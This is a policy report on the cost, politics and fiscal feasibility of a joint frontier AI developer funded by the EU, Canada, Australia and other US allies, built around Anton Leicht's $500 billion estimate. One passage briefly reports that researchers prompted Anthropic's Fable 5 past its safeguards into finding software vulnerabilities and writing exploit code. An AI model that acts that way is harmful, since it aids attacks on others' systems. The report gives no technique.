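# Could Europe, Canada, the UK, Australia, Japan and South Korea jointly pay for a frontier AI project?

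## The proposal and the events that prompted it

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. American companies lead in building them, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of the world, including the closest allies of the United States, pays to use their models. Since at least 2024, think tanks and university researchers have proposed that allied democracies pool public money and own a developer of such models themselves. In June 2026 Anton Leicht, a policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimated that a project of this kind would cost about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year.

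Leicht's essay *The Moonshot* (2026) gives the figure as a "rough approximation". In a podcast interview recorded on 19 June, he added that the sum "isn't actually that much money" for the right group of countries. He meant the G7 without the United States (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom), plus Australia, South Korea and the rest of Europe. He said they could afford it if all of them paid in.

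Leicht does not expect the governments to try. "In the real world, none of this will happen," he writes in the essay, and he would rather they bargained for secure access to American models. In the interview, he said that probably no treasury would happily buy its share today.

Leicht's case for the project depends on two premises. The first is that the best models will give whoever controls them a decisive economic and military lead. The second is that the US government increasingly decides who may use those models, and that allies cannot rely on its decisions. Leicht argues that a country that accepts both premises has to own a frontier model, because every cheaper option is a bet that one of them is false. Someone who rejects either premise can accept the $500 billion estimate as fair and still see no reason to spend the money. Leicht says he has disputed the premises himself, though he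 thinks recent evidence favours them. He says readers can take the plan as a serious proposal or as a demonstration of why nobody will carry it out.

### What the money would buy

More than half of the cost is for compute, the computing capacity (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run AI models. Training has two stages. In pre-training, a developer passes an enormous quantity of text and other data through the chips and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts that data well. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on particular skills and on how to behave. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Developers pay for training before they have anything to sell. Inference costs more as the number of users grows, but it usually brings in revenue.

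Research also uses a lot of compute. Developers run many experiments for each model they release, and the AI agents that now write much of their code need compute for inference. The few million dollars that people often cite for a Chinese model's final training run is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a whole programme. Leicht expects that in its early years a joint project would need less compute for inference than an American company, since it would have few customers, but perhaps more for research. He guesses that its total need would be about as large as the build-out that one major American developer has already scheduled.

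A finance ministry will also want to separate capital cost from operating cost. Capital cost is spending on things that last, such as chips, buildings and grid connections. Operating cost is recurring spending, such as salaries, electricity and rent. Compute is a capital cost if a developer buys the chips and an operating cost if it rents them. Anthropic, for example, pays $1.25 billion a month, by Leicht's account, to rent a data centre from the rival developer xAI. Budget rules in some countries treat capital spending more leniently than operating spending, which favours buying. But AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a project that wanted to stay at the frontier would have to buy new ones.

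### The order of 12 June

Leicht wrote the essay on the weekend after the US government cut foreigners off from what he describes as the leading frontier model. Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

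On the Friday of that week, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an article by lawyers on Mondaq, identified the order as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

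The government acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models already on the market could do the same, a conclusion in which it has an obvious interest. It nevertheless trained a new filter to block the technique, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Access returned on 1 July, so foreign users were without the models for 19 days.

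Leicht argues that allies were collateral damage in a dispute over domestic cybersecurity, and that officials in Washington had not seriously considered the effect on them. If he is right, no concession from Ottawa or Brussels would have prevented the damage.

How much the episode proves about American reliability is open to argument. It was short, American customers lost the models too, and it ended once the company had addressed the government's concern. But a private letter with immediate effect was enough to withdraw a commercial product worldwide, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A company that could check nationality could have kept serving its American customers. Something like that happened with Mythos 5, which came back for a set of US organisations on 26 June. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government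 over its other partners, including foreign ones. Ghaffary and Eastland add in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI limited its own new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the administration had approved, after the government simply asked it to.

Britain, which probably has the best working relations with the American developers of any ally, had a similar experience later in the year. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests new models before release by voluntary agreement with the companies. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold their newest models back from the institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico story relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not supply its Mythos 5.1 model, though the institute had tested OpenAI's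 GPT-6 Astra before its release. By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The allies had no say in the decision to impose either restriction, though both ended quickly.

### The allies' reaction and the Evian summit

The G7 leaders met at Evian, in France, from 15 to 17 June, while Fable 5 was still switched off. For the first time, the heads of several AI companies joined them in a working session, according to the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group (2026). On his way there, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had said the cut-off showed a need to "build out and diversify". *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) also quotes Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, on how vulnerable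 Europe or Canada would be without access to advanced models. Interest in alternatives partly predated the order. Canada had announced a plan earlier in June to help like-minded countries develop one, and the European Commission had published a package on technological sovereignty.

Most of the leaders at Evian, though, asked for access. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, said at the lunch that safe use of the best models was in both sides' interest. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted the technology to be available to all countries and said that Europe also had to catch up. The host, the French president Emmanuel Macron, appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy American AI that might stop working at any moment.

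The leaders also discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. According to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, the scheme would let partners use the most advanced American models despite the restrictions, partly to build better cyber defences, and Macron expected progress within weeks. Partners would first go through formal vetting to show that they posed no risk to national security, according to a diplomat, as reported by Bloomberg and Al Bayan's *ماكرون يبحث عن طريقة لتجاوز حظر ترامب على نماذج «أنثروبيك»*. The White House has its own "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies early access to top models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that outsiders understood little about it.

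None of this reached the G7's official text on the economy, *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). In its one paragraph on frontier AI, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks, including those for the financial sector, and ask a cyber expert group to share more information. They do not promise access or ask finance ministries to look at a joint developer. At the close of the summit, in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, Macron (2026) described a platform on which democracies would agree common standards and share information on security, which falls well short of a shared budget. A ministers' meeting was to follow in September.

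### Earlier proposals

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, had already proposed a joint developer, a "CERN for AI", in 2024, and it returned to the idea in 2025. CERN is the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954 and still fund jointly. It is evidence that governments can share the cost of a large scientific project for decades. The comparison is weaker on the product, because a frontier developer keeps its methods secret and competes for customers and staff, while CERN publishes its physics and has no customers to win over.

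In 2025 the Public AI Network, a group that campaigns for publicly accountable AI, argued for an "Airbus for AI". Airbus began in 1970 as a Franco-German consortium, with heavy government support, to compete with the American aircraft makers. This model centres on a company instead of a laboratory. Leicht also uses it to describe ownership, with the public carrying the early risk and holding the shares, some of which it could sell later. The history of Airbus suggests that catching up could take much longer than Leicht expects. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, more than thirty years after its founding, while Leicht allows his project about two years from launch to a frontier model.

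Researchers at Oxford in Britain, Mila (an AI institute in Montreal), KAIST (a South Korean university of science and technology) and elsewhere wrote *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* in November 2025, so the discussion had spread well beyond the EU before the events of June. Leicht added a sum, set by comparison with what an American developer is planning to build, and wrote when officials in several capitals had just seen a model become unavailable.

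### Which countries

Leicht says the full coalition of the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia could afford the project, but he thinks a different group of countries would join it. The full coalition has 32 countries, counting the EU's 27 members separately.

Leicht's core coalition is the EU, Canada and Australia, which he thinks a project could assemble at short notice. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea could be relied on to join, because they depend on American security guarantees and might do better from separate deals with Washington. They could join later, on less favourable terms, if American policy got worse. He would offer Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand cooperation without counting on them as members. In the interview he was more cautious and spoke of starting with Canada and as much of Europe as would join. Even the core is untested as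 a group, since Australia was not at the Evian discussion.

### Four questions

Whether these countries could pay depends on the size of their economies, their debts and their budget rules. Leicht says the full coalition could, but his claim needs to be checked separately for the core.

Whether these governments would pay is a political question, and he himself thinks they would not. The best available evidence is what they have already committed to AI.

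Even with the money, the project might not produce a frontier model. It would need around three million advanced chips from an American supplier, whose exports the US government can block. It would also need several thousand skilled staff, many of them from American companies. Leicht thinks it could deploy a frontier model within about two years of launch if things went well.

The last question is whether such a model would be worth the price. A finance minister who was satisfied on the other three could still refuse to pay if she expected American models to stay on sale most of the time and thought her country could cope with losing them for 19 days.

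## What the project would cost

Leicht's $500 billion is the rounded total of seven items, most of them guesses. The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht writes that he is no expert on chips or data centres and that his numbers "might be off by a lot". He is reasonably confident only of the order of magnitude.

| Item | What it covers | Cost over four years ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
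| Chips and data centres | About 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, in sites drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts | 275–300 |
| Measures to keep voters on side | Relief on electricity prices, payments to regions that host data centres, compensation for people who lose out | 80 |
| Staff | About 3,150 people, including compensation for the shares they give up by changing jobs | 65 |
| Existing AI companies | The useful half of the coalition's AI sector, at near its current valuation | 25 |
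| Rented compute | Capacity to work with until the project's own sites open | 25 |
| Energy | $3bn for electricity, $10bn for power generation and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign coding agents | Access to American AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| **Total** | | **486–511** |

Spending on chips and data centres, voters, and staff makes up more than 85 per cent of the total, so a large error in Leicht's estimate for any one of the other four items would hardly change it.

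### The price of chips and data centres

Most of 2026's largest data centre projects use Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Leicht's $275–300 billion has to pay for the buildings, cooling and networks as well as the chips, and works out at $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, or $46 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt.

Costs per gigawatt can refer to the power that the servers draw or the power that the whole site draws, which is typically about 1.3 times as much. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), a typical American site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes on computing hardware. Per gigawatt of site power, the total is closer to $30 billion. Leicht counts "all-in" power, so his cost per gigawatt seems to be at least 50% above the American norm.

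Leicht's chip count suggests a much smaller margin. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, at about 100,000 Blackwell chips and more than 200 megawatts. At that ratio, three million chips need more than 6 gigawatts. If that is server power, it would cost at least $264 billion at Epoch AI's price, and Leicht's figure is only 4 to 14 per cent higher. The brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt and $5.9 million per rack of 72 chips, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. If the rack price includes a share of the building, three million chips would cost about $246 billion and need about 7 gigawatts. Leicht's budget for the chips is therefore probably reasonable, but he has probably allowed slightly too little power.

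These estimates date from late 2025, and prices have risen since. Foxconn, which assembles servers for Nvidia, expects a site with Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Such a site would hold 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. Memory, which is in short supply in 2026, accounts for much of the increase. PC Gamer (2026) reported an outside estimate of $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack, including more than $2 million for memory. An Nvidia speaker at the company's Taipei keynote said a gigawatt costs $50–60 billion now and will soon cost $80–100 billion, according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *William Dally on AI infrastructure investment* (2026). Nvidia's figures are the highest, and it sells most of what goes into these sites.

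So Leicht's unit price was high for 2025 but is about the market rate in 2026. It now includes little of the premium he thinks the project would pay for being inexperienced and entering a crowded market.

A project that ordered in 2027 would buy Vera Rubin chips, as would its American rivals, so a ministry should not plan on buying three million Blackwell chips. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) found that early Vera Rubin systems delivered about five times the performance per dollar of Blackwell ones when running the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The test measured inference on engineering samples, so the gain in training may differ. To keep up, the project would have to roughly match its rivals' spending, however many chips that buys.

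### What the American developers spend

Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle is the wrong comparison for the project's cost, because these companies provide software to billions of people and much of their new capacity will serve customers. Their capital investments will total more than $700 billion in 2026, according to Brookings (2026), which is more than Leicht's project would spend in four years.

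A single developer's spending is a better comparison. Anthropic has committed $200 billion to Google over five years, according to Podcast Digest (2026), a podcast-summary newsletter and a weak source for a figure this large. It also rents xAI's Colossus data centre, for $15 billion a year according to Leicht but only $3–5 billion according to Podcast Digest. Together the two contracts cost Anthropic between $43 billion and $55 billion a year, and it has other suppliers, including Amazon. Leicht's total for bought and rented compute is $75–81 billion a year.

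Converting those contracts into gigawatts gives a rough check on the project's size. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt of servers costs an American cloud company about $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price spread over the equipment's life. At that rate, Anthropic's two contracts would support 5 to 6.5 gigawatts, or less after the suppliers' profit. That is about the size of Leicht's project, which he meant to match one major American developer's plans. OpenAI has announced a larger sum for its Stargate programme, over $100 billion a year according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), though it may not spend that much.

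The $25 billion for rented compute looks small beside these contracts. Over the roughly two years before the project's own sites opened, it would cover about $12 billion of rent a year, less than Anthropic pays for Colossus alone, if Leicht describes that contract correctly. Leicht hopes the money would give researchers more compute for experiments than they would have at a major American developer, but this is realistic only if the American companies use most of their capacity to serve customers.

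### Staff, voters and the smaller items

Leicht divides the staff into three tiers. Seven founders would together receive $2.5 billion in guaranteed pay, about 150 senior researchers would cost $10 billion, and 3,000 technical staff would cost $40 billion. Another $10 billion would compensate recruits for the shares they forfeit when they leave an American company. The total is $62.5 billion, which he rounds up.

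His assumptions don't account for all of this. He would pay the senior researchers $5–8 million a year each, which for 150 people over four years is $3–5 billion, about half of what he budgets. The 3,000 technical staff would be paid an average of $3.3 million a year. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues planned for the same number of people at an average of €500,000 a year in *CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' proposal. At that rate, paying the technical staff for four years would cost €6 billion.

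Leicht uses the higher figure because the project cannot offer shares that might multiply in value, so it has to pay in cash what American companies pay in stock. This is convincing for people who already work at those companies but less so for the rest, and a joint project could train some of its engineers or hire them from European firms and universities. Hiring half the technical staff at the lower rate would save about $17 billion.

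Money may not be enough to assemble the team. Meta has plenty of compute and data, but Abecassis and colleagues think it has struggled to reach the frontier partly because it lacks a critical mass of leading researchers. They are hopeful about recruitment because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But the project would most need engineers who have recently trained models at the largest scale, and citations are a poor way to identify them. Leicht also thinks the opportunity to recruit is closing, because American developers are sharing less internally and the value of hiring their former staff is falling.

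The $80 billion for voters has the weakest basis of any large item. Leicht gives no calculation for it. He calls it effectively a package of bribes and says it looks modest beside the hundreds of billions that governments spent on Covid and the energy crisis. Governments would have paid for some of it anyway, and a budget official could reasonably book it as energy or regional policy. It is also the only large item governments could cut without touching the technical programme. Leicht would advise against cutting it, because he thinks hostile electorates are the biggest uncertainty in the plan.

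The smaller items are plausible. The $25 billion for existing companies, such as France's Mistral, implies that the whole sector is worth about $50 billion. Owners usually want more than the current valuation, but the project could also hire people directly instead of buying their companies. The $3 billion for foreign coding agents is about $1 million for each of the 3,000 technical staff over 18 months. Leicht intends this as a large premium, since American developers might not want to sell to a competitor at all.

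### Whether the power would arrive in time

The project would need five or six gigawatts, roughly the electricity demand of five or six million American homes. According to Quartz (2026), five AI data centres of at least a gigawatt each are due to open in 2026, each belonging to a different company. The project would have to build about as much capacity as all five in four years, mostly in countries that have never built one that large. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined have less computing power than one Amazon site that Anthropic uses in Indiana. They found no major concentration of AI chips in Australia.

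They also estimated how long a developer needs, after approval, to get the first chips running at a 100-megawatt site. They put it at 24 months in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea, 42 in Germany, and two to three years in most of the other countries they studied. They allow another year to bring the whole site into use. The estimates exclude initial planning and land permits, and they have only low to moderate confidence in the figures outside the United States.

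On these timelines, a site started in Germany on the project's first day would reach full power after four and a half years, and one in a typical country after three to four. Leicht's schedule therefore depends on starting nearly every site in the first year, on land that already has permits and a grid connection. Some such land exists. France has identified twelve sites with the land permits done and four near power stations. As an example of European speed, Leicht cites the gas import terminals that Germany built within ten months in 2022. A developer can also save time by generating power on site while it waits for the grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that in the United States this brings the first chips into use a year sooner.

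Slow construction would also change when the money is due. Builders typically install the chips at the end, and hardware makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a site. Governments would probably pay less than $125 billion a year in the first two years and far more in the last two, although Nvidia might demand deposits.

Electricity is a small cost in comparison. At the American price that Epoch AI uses, 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 5.5-gigawatt project running at typical levels would pay about $2.9 billion a year, so Leicht's $3 billion covers about one year at full size. Foxconn expects an annual power bill of $1.3 billion per gigawatt, or about $7 billion a year for the project. The $10 billion for generation and grid work comes to about $1.8 billion per gigawatt, while Bernstein's analysts put generators and turbines alone at roughly $2 billion, about 6 per cent of the cost of a site.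 The energy estimate as a whole may be too low by $10 billion or more, about 2 per cent of the total.

### Why other estimates are far lower

Abecassis and colleagues projected that in 2028 the leading training run would cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster, a set of chips linked to work on one training run, would cost $20.6 billion to buy. The price of a run covers only the use of the chips for one model. A developer also has to pay for research and staff, and must start on the next model before the last one has paid for itself. Abecassis and colleagues accept that staying competitive takes continuous research beyond a single model, and they expect the infrastructure to cost tens of billions.

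They also think a partnership could get to or near the frontier without matching American spending, if it chose its research bets well. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral, whose models they describe as comparable to the best models but not as good. Leicht thinks such bets are long shots, because a company with much more compute would probably find any better method first.

The blueprint's cluster projection was also low from the start. It put the leading cluster of 2026 at $5.7 billion, but Epoch AI already estimated the month the blueprint came out that gigawatt sites cost about $30 billion. Epoch AI also expected Microsoft's Fairwater site to cost more than $100 billion when complete. The projection covers only hardware, which explains a small part of the gap. An earlier Epoch AI study had warned that a leading data centre could cost as much as $200 billion within a few years, according to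 ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center*.

The Centre for Future Generations' proposal is more like Leicht's because it covers a whole organisation. Juijn and colleagues asked for €30–35 billion over three years and itemised €31.5 billion of it: €24.5 billion for chips, networks and buildings, €4.5 billion for staff, €1.5 billion for energy and €1 billion for other operations. They planned to buy 200,000 Nvidia units with two Blackwell chips each, at about €61,000 per chip including networks and buildings. Leicht's price per chip is higher, but the main difference is that he wants seven and a half times as many chips.

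Their number was reasonable in 2024. OpenAI and xAI were expecting sites with 100,000 of the same units in 2025, and Juijn and colleagues aimed to be competitive with them by 2026. They also advised the EU not to try to beat American companies using the same methods, and instead proposed several research programmes on more trustworthy kinds of AI. Others already expected much higher costs. Belfield thought in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that a frontier training run in 2030 would need 5 gigawatts and cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

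| What the price covers | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One leading training run in 2028 | $6.6bn | Abecassis and colleagues |
| One leading cluster in 2028 | $20.6bn | Abecassis and colleagues |
| A public laboratory with 400,000 chips, for three years | €31.5bn | Juijn and colleagues |
| The investment behind one training run in 2030 | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Belfield |
| A whole developer with 3 million chips, for four years | $486–511bn | Leicht |

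### What Leicht leaves out

Leicht's budget covers only four years, but most of the costs would continue after that. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that data centres replace their chips every four years. Based on Epoch AI's split between hardware and other costs, replacing the project's chips once would cost $188–205 billion, or about $50 billion for each year of their life. Adding about $14 billion for staff and $3–7 billion for electricity brings the cost of maintaining the same computing capacity to roughly $65–70 billion a year. This estimate depends heavily on how long the chips last. Epoch AI calculates that the annual cost of a gigawatt falls from $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

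The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), observes that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. To stay at the frontier, the project would have to keep training new models at a similar pace, on clusters that grow each year. A finance ministry that approved $500 billion for four years would therefore in practice be approving a permanent programme.

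Leicht also budgets little for inference. He expects the first users to be the coalition's governments and private customers with high security needs, and he suggests that member states might then push domestic companies to use the project's models. If that worked, serving those companies would require far more capacity, at about $47 billion per gigawatt at Foxconn's price. Leicht expects governments to subsidise the project at first, but he does not estimate the operating losses.

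The budget also omits training data. Most of it is free on the internet, but Abecassis and colleagues point out that developers pay experts to write and label the most expensive kind. Security could cost more than Leicht allows, since he prices only "somewhat secure" data centres. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company could reliably keep out organised criminals, let alone the intelligence services of a capable state, which would obviously be interested in this project. The budget leaves out interest on the money that governments would borrow.

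### The cost of delay

Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a six-month wait for budget approval would add at least $100 billion, and that by the time treasuries had agreed to $600 billion, the project would need "like $1 trillion". He gave three reasons: fewer chips would be available, American developers would be further ahead and less willing to sell access to their coding agents, and the US government would be more alert to the project and more likely to retaliate. Reed, who interviewed him, summarised this as about $100 billion for every six months. At that rate, the price would have risen to nearly $570 billion by October 2026.

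Leicht did not show how he got the figure, but it can be checked against the blueprint's projection, in which the leading cluster's cost grows by a factor of about 1.9 a year. If the project had to keep up with that growth, a six-month delay would add $104–114 billion to the cost of its chips and data centres. Each further month of delay would add more than the last, and the total would pass $1 trillion after about 19 months. The Epoch AI study that ITPro reported found that the number of chips in leading systems grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. That slower growth would add $73–79 billion in six months if chip prices stayed the same.

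Both calculations assume that the American build-out continues at its recent speed, which it might not. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the capital spending of the five largest builders was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. If they had to slow down, the project would have less to catch up with and might buy its chips more cheaply. Waiting is so expensive only if the project aims to match the frontier as it advances, because a fixed level of capability gets cheaper over time, as the gains from Vera Rubin show.

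Delays after the launch would also cost money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a year's delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its lifetime, more than if its electricity price doubled. For 5.5 gigawatts, that would be about $30 billion. Most of that is lost revenue, and the project would have no revenue to lose in its early years. But it would still have to pay its staff about $14 billion a year while they waited for compute, and rent compute for longer.

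### Low, central and high cases

The three cases below use Leicht's definition of the project, which runs for four years and ends with a first frontier model. They exclude large-scale inference and the replacement of chips. The low case uses Epoch AI's 2025 price of $30 billion per gigawatt of site power and assumes governments spend half of what Leicht budgets for staff and voters. The central case uses Foxconn's $47 billion plus an assumed 10 per cent for inexperience. The high case uses $80 billion, the bottom of the range Nvidia's speaker expected soon. Each case includes the cost of the equivalent of two years of electricity at full power, at Epoch AI's price in the low case and Foxconn's in the others.

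| $bn over four years | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the project | 5 GW | 5.5 GW | 6 GW |
| Chips and data centres | 150 | 284 | 480 |
| Staff | 33 | 65 | 65 |
| Voters | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Existing companies, rented compute and coding agents | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| Energy | 15 | 24 | 26 |
| **Total** | **291** | **506** | **704** |

The central case is close to Leicht's figure, largely because his price per gigawatt is close to the current one. The total depends most on that price. Raising it from $30 billion to $80 billion, with everything else as in the central case, increases the total from $387 billion to $662 billion. Halving the staff budget saves $33 billion, and halving the measures for voters saves $40 billion. Going from 5 to 6 gigawatts adds about $54 billion.

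The low case is the least likely because it requires chip prices to return to their 2025 level while demand is still rising. Member governments would have little influence over that price, because Nvidia sells the chips and American technology companies are the main competing buyers. They would have more influence over when the project starts. Starting the central case a year later would add about $256 billion if the cost of leading clusters kept growing by a factor of 1.9 each year.

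## How much the countries could pay

Leicht claims that the full coalition could afford the project because $125 billion a year is about a third of one per cent of the 32 countries' combined GDP (gross domestic product, the value of what an economy produces in a year). His estimate of the share is right, but finance ministries also have to consider how much more these governments can borrow and how much of their money is already committed elsewhere.

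### The size of the economies

| | GDP, 2026 ($tn) | Government revenue (% of GDP) | Gross government debt (% of GDP) | Deficit (% of GDP) | Ten-year borrowing cost, early 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (27 countries) | ~22.5 | ~46 | ~83 | ~3 | ~3.2 |
| – Germany | 5.47 | ~47 | ~65 | ~4 | ~2.8 |
| – France | 3.55 | ~52 | 118 | ~5 | ~3.4 |
| – Italy | 2.70 | ~47 | 138 | ~3 | ~3.4 |
| United Kingdom | 4.27 | ~40 | ~104 | ~4 | ~4.4 |
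| Canada | 2.3 | ~42 | 111 | 2–3 | ~3.3 |
| Japan | 4.34 | ~37 | above 189 | ~2 | ~2.2 |
| South Korea | 2.25 | ~23 | ~55 | ~2 | ~3.5 |
| Australia | 2.11 | ~36 | ~51 | 2–3 | ~4.7 |

Most of the GDP figures are forecasts the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published in October 2026. The data publisher Visual Capitalist compiled them, and the news sites Zakon, in Kazakhstan, and Denar, in North Macedonia, reported them. Canada's is the World Bank's 2025 figure, taken from World Report Now's *GDP by country*.

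The EU total is an estimate. According to StatisticsTimes' *European Union countries by GDP* (2025), Germany, France and Italy make up over half of the EU economy. Their combined GDP is $11.7 trillion, so the EU's is less than $23.4 trillion. If their share is 52 per cent, the EU's GDP is about $22.5 trillion.

Italy's debt ratio is the IMF's October forecast for 2026, as reported by the Greek news site Newsbeast. The ratios for France and Canada come from the IMF's April forecasts, as listed in Mappr's *Mapped*. Japan's ratio is falling slowly and should still be 189 per cent in 2031. Figures marked with a tilde, and the two deficits given as ranges, are approximate. The deficits and borrowing costs are from the start of 2026, before oil prices and bond yields rose and made both worse.

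The EU's GDP figure already includes Germany, France and Italy. They are easy to count twice, because people often describe the coalition as "the G7 without the United States, plus the rest of Europe" and then add the EU total to a list of G7 members. Double counting would inflate the full coalition's GDP from $37.8 trillion to $49.5 trillion and make the project look about a quarter cheaper relative to GDP than it is.

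Exchange rates also affect how much each country could pay. Jiji Press's *Japan Projected to Rank 6th in 2027 GDP, behind India, U.K* (2026) attributes the fall in Japan's ranking mainly to the weak yen. Economists often correct for exchange rates by comparing what money buys in each country. The uncorrected dollar figure is more useful for this project because the largest purchase is chips from an American company. A country whose currency falls against the dollar has to pay more in its own currency for the same share.

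### $125 billion a year as a share

| | Full coalition | Core coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Combined GDP | $37.8tn | $26.9tn |
| Combined government revenue | $15.9tn | $12.1tn |
| **$125bn a year** as a share of GDP | 0.33% | 0.46% |
| as a share of revenue | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| **$250bn a year** as a share of GDP | 0.66% | 0.93% |
| as a share of revenue | 1.6% | 2.1% |

Without Britain, Japan and South Korea, the other countries would pay about 40 per cent more, but the core coalition would still pay less than half a per cent of its GDP. The scenarios in the bottom half of the table are a realistic possibility if the project starts late.

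The payments would also be larger towards the end. If 70 per cent of the $500 billion fell in the last two years, governments would pay $175 billion in each, or 0.46 per cent of the full coalition's GDP and 0.65 per cent of the core's.

These percentages of GDP understate how hard the project would be to fund. A finance ministry does not control GDP, or even most of its own revenue, which goes to pensions, health care, salaries and interest every year. New programmes compete for what is left and for the yearly growth in revenue. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) forecast in April that the euro area would grow by 1.1 per cent in 2026. If the core coalition's revenue grew at the same rate, it would rise by about $130 billion after inflation, and the first year of the project would use up almost all of that increase.

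Rich democracies spent 0.33 per cent of their national income on foreign aid in 2024, the same share that the project would take from the full coalition. Even a share this small competes with other spending. Britain decided in 2025 to cut its aid budget from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. A government that made that cut would not easily find 0.3 per cent for an AI project.

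After the fourth year, maintaining the same computing capacity would still cost $65–70 billion a year, or about 0.25 per cent of the core coalition's GDP.

### Who can still borrow

Fiscal space is how much more a government can borrow or spend before its creditors, budget rules or voters stop it. Nobody can measure it exactly, because these limits can change quickly. The IMF uses a narrower measure called the fiscal gap, which compares a government's expected primary balance (revenue minus spending before interest) with the balance that would stop its debt from growing faster than its economy.

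In *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes*, IMF officials Dabla-Norris and Valdes (2026) project that governments worldwide will run a primary deficit of about 3.3 per cent of GDP in 2026 and would have to cut it to about 2.6 per cent to stabilise their debt. They expect a further adjustment of similar size to be necessary later. These figures include the United States and China, so they are only a rough guide to the coalition's finances. Still, if governments borrowed the money, the project would add 0.33 to 0.46 per cent of GDP to their deficits, while stabilising debt worldwide would require cutting deficits by about 0.7 per cent of GDP.

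Dabla-Norris and Valdes report that the average ten-year government bond yield in the G7 rose by more than one percentage point between February and September 2026, to its highest level in nearly two decades. The yield is the annual return that investors require to lend to a government. They attribute the rise partly to oil prices, persistent inflation, high debt, and stronger investment and growth expectations linked to AI. The American build-out that the project would have to match may therefore be making the project more expensive to finance.

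The borrowing costs in the table average about 3.3 per cent, weighted by GDP. With another percentage point added, interest on $500 billion would come to roughly $22 billion a year. Borrowing more could also raise the cost of the debt these governments already have. The US Congressional Budget Office assumes that each extra percentage point of debt relative to GDP raises interest rates by about 0.02 points. The project would add 1.3 points to the full coalition's debt-to-GDP ratio. On that assumption, the coalition's existing debt of about $36 trillion would cost roughly $10 billion a year more once governments had refinanced it. Leicht's budget omits both sums, though neither would be ruinous.

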